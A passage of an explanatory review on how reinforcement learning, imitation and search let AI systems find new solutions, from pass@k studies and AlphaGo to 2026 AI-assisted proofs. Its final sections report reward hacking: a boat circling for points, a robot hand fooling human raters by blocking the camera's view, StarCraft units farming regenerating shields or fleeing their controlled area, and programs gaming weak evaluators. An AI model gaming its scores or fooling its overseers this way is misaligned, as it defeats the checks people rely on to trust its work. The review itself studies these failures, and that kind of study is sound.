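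RL is hard to start when a model succeeds only once in a million attempts, because the model would almost never receive a reward. Qu distinguishes three cases by what a model can do before RL. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, RL can make them more common. If it can carry out each step but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination only if some complete attempts succeed during training. If it cannot carry out the steps, a developer usually has to teach them by other means first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples of the combined steps was enough for RL to start working.

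### Evidence of solutions beyond the base model's reach

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. The model learns rules for replacing groups of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". RL then rewards it for reducing a long string to a particular letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time takes more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model has to find shortcuts, such as combining the two rules above to replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

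Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could reliably solve the hardest kinds within 16 tries. It first got better at using the basic rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training it began to use valid shortcuts more often, and after about 12,500 it used them more than the basic rules. The language model Qwen3-4B showed a similar result when simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found compact solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 tries before.

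The researchers also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts, using the same problems and the same check. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving while the RL model continued to improve. A model that imitates a successful attempt copies all of it, including any invalid step that happened not to make the answer wrong. RL also uses failed attempts, so it makes an invalid step less likely if that step is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Models trained with either method tried many shortcuts, but RL kept a larger share of valid ones.

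Each of these shortcuts condenses rules the base model already knew. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report skills that also build on existing knowledge in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model separate functions for transforming strings of text, then used RL on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than those in training, and the skill carried over to a different task. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

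Other experiments on combining skills give conflicting results on how much RL can do alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only when the model had already been trained on some chains in supervised fine-tuning. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL made models much better at individual mathematical skills, but they still scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Qu's account may explain the conflict, since RL can learn a combination only if the model happens to produce it during training.

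The ability to combine skills also seems to carry over to more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematics problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores, so they do not show that the base models could never have solved the chains. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After RL, a model could handle more numbers than in training and arrange its calculations in patterns it had not practised, but it remained weak on certain lopsided patterns.

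Another possibility is that most RL runs are too short. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others, as arguing that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Shortcuts appeared late in the letter task, which fits this explanation, and Yue and colleagues' table stops at 450 steps. But the two tasks are too different to compare step counts directly, and the number of solvable problems in Yue and colleagues' run was falling, with no sign of recovery.

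Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of groups in which every solution fails. They sampled 256 solutions to each training problem, chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then trained the model with ordinary RLVR on suitably hard problems. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models. On average, the trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 tries than the models they started from, while models trained with plain RLVR solved half a point fewer.

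Of 538 cases where a starting model failed all 256 tries, the trained models solved 226, but they failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The result cannot be credited to trial and error alone, because each cycle begins with imitation. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 tries, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base, a closely related model, solved 68% of four years' problems with as many tries. Differences in the prompt or the answer length allowed might explain this, and the starting models may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

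### Losing variety and getting it back

RLVR reduces variety partly because a method that works slightly more often gets rewarded more often, so the model uses it more and it earns still more rewards. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, restored only part of what Yue and colleagues' RL models had lost. A small penalty for departing from the base model left first-try accuracy about the same and made the score at 128 tries much worse. Such a penalty discourages extreme departures, but it doesn't reward a model for keeping several good methods.

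Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found a more effective remedy in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, trained it on logic puzzles alone, and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems, with 32 tries for each.

| Stage of training | Mathematics problems solved within 32 tries |
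|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| Copying another model's puzzle solutions | 23% |
| Plain RL on puzzles | 29% |
| RL with a bonus for novelty | 36% |

To find out what RL had changed, the team sorted passages of the model's reasoning by type. Plain RL roughly doubled the length of the longest unbroken runs of calculating and checking. It also cut tentative guesses by 70% and abandoned approaches by 80%. The model had become better at carrying out a plan and less likely to change it.

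The bonus rewarded correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before RL. This is nearly the opposite of a human anchor, because it encourages the model to depart from its earlier behaviour. Guessing and backtracking recovered, and the model solved seven more problems than with plain RL. That difference is small, and 32 tries are too few to show that the starting model could not have caught up given more. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the RL model was still ahead at 128 tries and lost its lead only at 256.

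### Demonstrations or rewards in fine-tuning

Developers can also improve a language model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. One was to reach 24 using the numbers on four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was to follow directions through a city. The directions were given as compass points in training and as "left" and "right" in the test.

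Both methods started from the same model, an 11-billion-parameter Llama that had already received some fine-tuning. The table gives the model's accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After more demonstrations | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
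| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL's own gains were modest, especially in the card game, so most of the gap comes from the harm done by training on demonstrations. RL also depended on the earlier fine-tuning, which had taught the model to give answers in a usable format.

Later studies have shown that better demonstrations remove much of the difference in generalisation between fine-tuning and RL. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Chu and colleagues' demonstrations did not include long chains of thought. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) added such reasoning to the demonstrations and varied the instructions. Fine-tuning then matched or beat RL on the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, even with changed rules and harder problems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues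 (2026) report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that fine-tuning generalised as well as RL when both methods could use the same total number of attempted solutions, and better than RL when the demonstrations came from a careful mix of sources.

The choice may also depend on the model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning before RL mainly helps weak base models and can harm strong ones. It also covers a study that traced some reported improvements over the standard order (fine-tuning, then RL) to bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, the standard order worked best.

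RL seems to preserve more of what a model already knew than fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up objects. At the same level of skill in the new task, RL had harmed the models' other abilities much less than fine-tuning had. The best predictor of this harm was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, which was smaller with RL even though the researchers had not penalised it.

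Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to RL learning from the model's own attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra on 6% of tries and by listing cases on 4%, and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the same proportions, using algebra 60% of the time and lists 40%, and is 2.3 nats away from the original model. Training on demonstrations that always use a method the model would choose once in 10,000 tries would move it 9.2 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the usual form of RL reaches the closest successful policy.

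By this measure, however, a model can stay close and still lose one of its two methods. A policy that used only algebra would be 2.8 nats away, just half a nat further than the closest one. Low drift is therefore compatible with the uniform openings that Zhang and colleagues observed.

RL's advantage again depends on the data. In a small image-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels that would move the original model least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, and fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. Imitating a very different teacher, however, can move a language model further from its human-trained starting point than RL does.

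### How far the results apply to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the RL runs on competition mathematics often lasted only a few hundred steps. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the link they found between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration, and tasks in which a model acts repeatedly and responds to the results might let RL discover what it did not in their tests.

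Some of the reasoning should apply to models of any size. A group of solutions that all fail gives GRPO no reward signal, however large the model is, and a stronger base model will have fewer such groups on a given set of problems. The number of tries a base model needs to catch up with its RL-trained version is much less likely to transfer, because it depends on how hard the problems are, how long RL lasted and what the model could do beforehand. If a small base model catches up at 100 tries, that is weak evidence about a frontier system.

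Outside researchers usually cannot repeat the comparison on a frontier system because they cannot sample its base model. Even a major discovery by the system, such as the mathematical results of 2026, does not show how often the base model would have found the same solution.

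## Discoveries credited to trial and search

### Move 37

Move 37, the fifth-line shoulder hit in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, surprised the people who had built the program. Marc Lanctot, one of them, told Dharna and colleagues about watching the game with other DeepMind staff in London. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the moves to the room, paused and said he would not expect to see this one in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be.

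According to Cade Metz's Wired article *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016), AlphaGo's network trained on human games estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play move 37. AlphaGo's search chose the move anyway, guided by an evaluation of positions learned largely from self-play. Move 37 therefore shows that a system trained first on human games can depart from human play, but not what trial and error can find without human examples.

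People can play such moves too. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 split AlphaGo's stones, and Metz reports that AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo responded badly and lost the game, its only loss of the match. The network that produced these estimates learned mostly from online games between strong amateurs, so a top professional may have been more likely to play the same moves.

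AlphaGo's win in the second game is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo also won three of the other four games and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Professionals later adopted the idea, which is better evidence, though they could have been following a fashion, as backgammon players partly were when they gave up slotting on a roll of 2-1.

### Libratus and the oversized bet

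Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em poker, started without any human games. It learned a table of strategies by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, although Dharna and colleagues mistakenly describe it as based on neural networks. The program played against itself and, for each decision, kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. It then chose alternatives in proportion to those totals. For example, if calling would have earned 30 more chips so far and raising 10 more, it would call 75% of the time and raise 25%. During a match, it also searched for a more precise strategy for the hand in progress. Its designers supplied the rules and a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and bets.

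In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2017) that it won an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, far more than luck could plausibly explain. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Noam Brown recalls that the professionals lost even though each evening they received a log of every hand the program had held.

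The new idea was the overbet, a bet much larger than the pot. With $100 in the pot, Brown says, people would usually bet between $25 and $100, and an adventurous player might bet $150. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Good players avoided overbets because they were common among bad players. Experts had missed how well such bets work with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs.

A simplified last round of betting shows why the mixture matters. Suppose that the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, the pot is P, the bet is B, and a share x of such bets are bluffs. A caller wins P + B against a bluff and otherwise loses B, so calling breaks even when

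x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B / (P + 2B)

For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, x, the share of bets that should be bluffs, is one third. For a $10,000 bet it is 49.8%, so the opponent faces nearly even odds of a bluff with a hundred times the pot at stake. A player who bluffs more often than this loses money to anyone who calls, while opponents have no reason to call a player who never bluffs. Brown remembers experts thinking for five minutes while holding the second-best possible hand. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

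Whether a strategy counts as new can depend on when it is found. M-FOS, a 2022 method for training agents to influence how their opponents learn, produced zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that secures a player a disproportionate share of the gains from a repeated game. Theorists had first described the strategy only in 2012, and M-FOS produced it without drawing on their work. Dharna and colleagues point out that M-FOS could easily have found it first.

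### Searching with a language model

Trial and search can also work on computer programs. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model that writes programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the loop in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023):

1. People write the evaluator and a simple starting program, and mark the part that the model may change.
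2. The system picks two of the better programs found so far and shows them to the model in order of score.
3. The model writes another version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. If it works, the system stores it with its score, and the cycle begins again.

A run typically generates about a million new programs. The system keeps several separate populations so that a single early success does not take over the search. From time to time it discards the weaker half of these populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the surviving populations.

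The FunSearch loop does not train the language model, which suggests changes that are more sensible than random ones. The model learned from text and code written mostly by people, so FunSearch is search guided by imitation. As in the pass@k experiments, many tries and an automatic check make up for a low success rate.

One of FunSearch's results concerns cap sets, which resemble a puzzle in the card game Set. Each of that game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a set among them. Mathematicians ask the same question for any number of features. With eight features there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

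The collection is easy to check because any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set. A computer only needs to look for that third card for each of the 130,816 pairs. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the researchers and a mathematician who had worked on cap sets, could also read the programs. In a related problem, the team noticed a symmetry in the code that they had not known about and used it to find still better constructions.

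Crediting these discoveries to AI alone understates the human contribution. For cap sets, people wrote the program that builds a collection by adding one card at a time, and FunSearch changed only the rule for which card to try next.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger language models and can rewrite whole programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the 4-by-4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers.

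The saving compounds because each entry of the grid can itself be a smaller matrix. When nested five levels deep, the method multiplies 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Anyone can verify the method by expanding its formulas and checking that they give the right product.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard human-written program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradual numerical adjustment. It evolved this into a better search program, which found the method with 48 multiplications. That method used complex numbers even to multiply matrices of real numbers. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic improved on it by publishing a version that did not need complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

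The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also with only a small language model, so both the search and the language model's knowledge contributed.

### AlphaTensor, which learned without human text

An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, worked on the same problem without a language model. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues describe it in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). AlphaTensor learned to play a one-player game that starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers representing matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple block that corresponds to one multiplication and loses the player one point. The aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned through the same cycle of search and training as AlphaGo Zero.

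AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, not with ordinary numbers. For multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one, AlphaTensor reduced the lowest known number of multiplications in ordinary arithmetic from 80 to 76.

The system learned partly from demonstrations, none of them produced by a person. Breaking a block into simple ones is hard, but adding simple blocks together is easy, so the researchers generated examples by adding random simple blocks, which gave them problems with known answers. Human knowledge shaped the network's design and the decision to treat matrix multiplication as this game, which relied on decades of mathematics.

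AlphaTensor is therefore stronger evidence than FunSearch or AlphaEvolve that trial and search can find something new without imitating people. But it is much less flexible, because researchers would have to design another game for each new kind of problem. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat one of its records. They started from its 96-multiplication method for 5-by-5 matrices, again in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and used their own search to reduce it to 95.

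### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are far more important, but it is harder to tell which method of learning led to them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain points where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero all lie on one line. It implies that the primes are spread as evenly as they could be.

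Alpöge began with a human idea, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis for a simpler mathematical system that mirrors the whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments, taking on more as they went. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

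Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, read Alpöge's notes and told the news agency AFP that he did not think any human had been close to finding this proof. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that he also expects there to be simpler ways to prove it.

The proof was a 17-million-line library in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean accepts a theorem only if a small program called the kernel can derive it from basic axioms. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the communities used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never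 to accept an incorrect proof.

This evidence doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because nobody has published a comparison with Claude's base model. The six weeks of work involved many attempts and a reliable check, but Anthropic has not disclosed how Claude generated its arguments or how many of them failed.

Anthropic gave more detail about an earlier result, from August 2026. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the points in question lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. The work took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output. The key step was a new combination of mostly human work, including recent results by several mathematicians and a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

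### A counterexample in five pages

A proof that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026 is very different in scale. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers maps at least one line into itself, although it may stretch or rotate the points along that line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar is true in infinitely many dimensions. Its best-known form asks whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, that it maps into itself. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space, and a bounded operator is a linear transformation that cannot stretch vectors without limit.

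Experts had tried to prove that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced such a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap appeared. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general class of spaces in the 1980s, published another argument for yes in 2023. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

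An internal research model found the argument on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. While working on the problem, the model had read an OpenAI construction from October 2026 of an operator with no *hyperinvariant* subspace, meaning one preserved by every operator that commutes with the original. That is an easier result to prove, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones.

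Both constructions build an infinite operator out of finite blocks. OpenAI's separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. Each projection gives the operator an invariant subspace, so this method could not solve the harder problem. Claude's construction instead links copies of one block with small perturbations. This new step is modest and easy to identify, and it depended on a result that another laboratory's AI had produced only weeks earlier.

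The proof also exists in Lean. A computer can confirm that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) examined both questions. The auditors ran the proof through three independent checkers and expanded every definition in the statement to confirm that it concerns Hilbert space. As a further test, they deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and the proof failed as it should.

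### Must machine discoveries be hard to read?

In a lecture at the mathematicians' congress of July 2026, Terence Tao warned that an important result might soon be proved and verified without anyone being able to understand or explain it, according to OKDIARIO's *Los matemáticos avisan*. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared four months later seemed to be such a case. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that no human understood the proof yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

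Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged that the proof's code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two much shorter versions that prove the same results.

| Result | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | Lean | 17 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis, written for readability | Lean | about 300,000 lines |
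| Riemann hypothesis, compact | Lean | about 76,000 lines |
| Invariant subspace problem | Lean | 3,753 lines |
| Invariant subspace problem | Ordinary paper | 5 pages |
| Jacobian conjecture | Formula | one social media post |

More than 99% of the original proof's length was therefore unnecessary and came from how Alpöge and Claude had found and written it. A search for any valid argument does not favor short ones unless someone rewards brevity.

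The 76,000 lines of code don't show how difficult the proof is or explain it, but people have begun to extract an explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size can only be zero. Rubinstein's longer written account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results.

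The invariant subspace paper never posed this problem. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of its construction. The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case. Under the conjecture, a polynomial function always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three or more dimensions. As SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains, a counterexample must have a constant determinant and send two different points to the same place. A mathematician can check both properties by calculation.

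Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, was less impressed by this result than many of his colleagues. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he argues that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but easy for machines. On that view, the formula was new to experts but did not contain much of a new idea. It was also unforeseen yet easy to verify, so a discovery can be surprising without being obscure.

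Humans also produce proofs that nobody can easily read. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of twentieth-century algebra, took up more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. A proof's readability depends on the problem, on how much work someone has put into simplifying the proof, and on who or what found it.

### How experts absorb a machine's ideas

People can learn from a machine's results even if they cannot follow how it reached them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this using 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program compared the chance of winning after the player's choice with the chance after its own. By this measure, the quality of human play improved markedly after superhuman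 programs appeared.

Players also began to make more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. If professionals had only memorised the programs' most common openings, their play might have become less varied. But a player can also make a new move by memorising a line that only programs have played, so the result does not prove that people became more inventive on their own. The quality of play was also measured by a program, so players scored higher for playing like it. It is still plausible that they improved, because such programs are far stronger than any human.

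In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people ideas directly from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess entirely by self-play. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The team looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

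The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. It counted as teachable if another network improved on unseen positions after training on examples of it, and as new if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and attempted a fresh set. All four did better in the final round than in the first. With so few players and no comparison group, practice or easier positions could account for part of the improvement. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the grandmasters had in effect learned to predict its moves.

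Surprise depends on the observer as well as the system. Professionals study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, as backgammon players earlier studied TD-Gammon's openings, and both groups came to expect moves that would once have seemed strange. The trade-off between novelty and predictability can therefore weaken as experts become familiar with an idea. But this learning takes years and depends on the system not changing. A program that keeps improving, or that faces new problems every day, may produce surprises faster than experts can absorb them. Copying a move also does not always mean accepting the strategy behind it, as Markus Zijlstra's reluctance to play Diplodocus's full German opening shows.

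### What a record of successes leaves out

Companies and researchers choose which discoveries to announce. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, in less than four days. Days later, the company said the same internal model had solved more than 100 other long-standing open problems but did not name them, according to La Opinión's *Por qué la IA podría reescribir las matemáticas tal como las conocemos* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not judge how important those problems were or know how many others the model had tried and failed to solve.

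The Navier–Stokes result reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, according to ENTER.CO. These figures matter because a method that succeeds after 10,000 parallel attempts differs greatly from one that succeeds on the first, and the finished proof doesn't show which was used.

AlphaEvolve's developers tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Most of its successes were therefore rediscoveries, which a list of breakthroughs would leave out. These rates apply only to problems that the researchers had chosen as suitable.

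Records of discoveries also don't show which ideas came from the machine and which were human ideas it started with. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University points out that OpenAI's system followed an approach that other mathematicians had been developing for years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford thinks that AI has widened the range of what people can prove but not the range of ideas they can explore. Overbets and AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are evidence against extending that view to all fields, but both come from games, where a system can generate unlimited experience of its own.

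Nearly every case here also had an easy and reliable way to check results. A game has a winner, a computer can multiply out a formula, and Lean rejects invalid proof steps, so nobody had to predict how the system would behave. A million bad programs used some of FunSearch's computing time but did no other harm, because the evaluator discarded them.

The same kind of search can also exploit flaws in the evaluator that scores its results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and the researchers had to guard against programs that earned high scores this way. Some evaluators, for example, tested a condition at a limited number of points, so a program could satisfy it at those points while violating it between them. The researchers could fix the evaluator and rerun the search, but this is much harder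 when a system acts in the world and its mistakes have consequences before anyone has checked them.

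## Unexpected failures of reward-trained systems and of imitators

Stories about misbehaving AI mostly circulate by word of mouth, which makes them hard to check. To collect first-hand versions, Dharna and colleagues sent a call to their professional networks, posted it on social media, and contacted researchers who had told them such stories at conferences. Sixteen of their 26 cases are new accounts, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would, for example, blackmail someone.

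The collection's call for submissions asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave reward hacking as an example. A reward-trained boat that races in circles fits that description, but an imitation-trained car that drifts off the road probably does not, because developers have long expected such failures from the theory of compounding errors. The collection therefore cannot show which kind of system fails more often, but it is good evidence of how failures happen.

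### Flawed scores

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two routes to reward hacking. In the first, the score is flawed, and the system earns it through behaviour that the task allows but nobody wanted. Designers usually correct this by rewarding something else. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but a flaw in the environment lets the system reach it in a way the designers thought impossible. Designers usually respond by repairing the environment. Some cases involve both flaws.

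OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an RL agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress towards the finish. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

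An example with invented numbers shows how a boat can hit more targets by circling than by finishing the course. Suppose the course has 60 targets and takes two minutes to complete, while a circle with three targets takes five seconds. In two minutes the boat can complete 24 circles and hit 72 targets. A human player would have understood from the other boats and the finish line that the aim was to win the race. The researchers understood this too, and assumed that the score would reflect it.

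OpenAI suggested imitation as one remedy. Most people try to finish the course, so a system that copied them would do the same, even if circling earned more points. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently, so nobody could have found the problem by reading the scoring rule alone.

In another experiment, a system learned to control a simulated robot hand using a reward inferred from people's choices. The hand was supposed to grasp an object. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its movements and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The judges knew that the hand had to hold the object, but every clip showed the scene from the same angle, and they could not see depth on the screen. When the hand moved between the camera and the object, it appeared to be holding the object, so people approved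 of those clips and training made the movement more common. To address this, the researchers added visual cues that made distances easier to judge.

The third case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate policy controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units' health or shields, so that the policies would get feedback before they could win. But the shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it at once earns 150, but destroying its shield and letting it recover fully ten times before the kill earns 650. The policies learned to spare enemies they could have killed, wait for their shields to recover, and attack again. A human player would have known that damage matters only because it helps win the battle.

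Designers often reward a substitute for the real goal because the real goal is too hard to reach by chance. In the game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing if rewarded only for winning. Designers therefore commonly reward the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

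### Flawed environments

The StarCraft units also learned to exploit a weakness in the software around the game. In some experiments without the extra reward for damage, the reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought the units were learning to fight. The units had actually learned to run out of the area in which their policies controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well, so the units received correct rewards for winning without their learned policies doing the fighting.

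A flawed environment can also be a learned imitation of a real one. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, then trained a policy inside its predictions. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and even put out fireballs that were forming. These movements had no such effect in the real game because the policy had exploited errors in the network's predictions. A policy can similarly exploit errors in a learned model of human behaviour.

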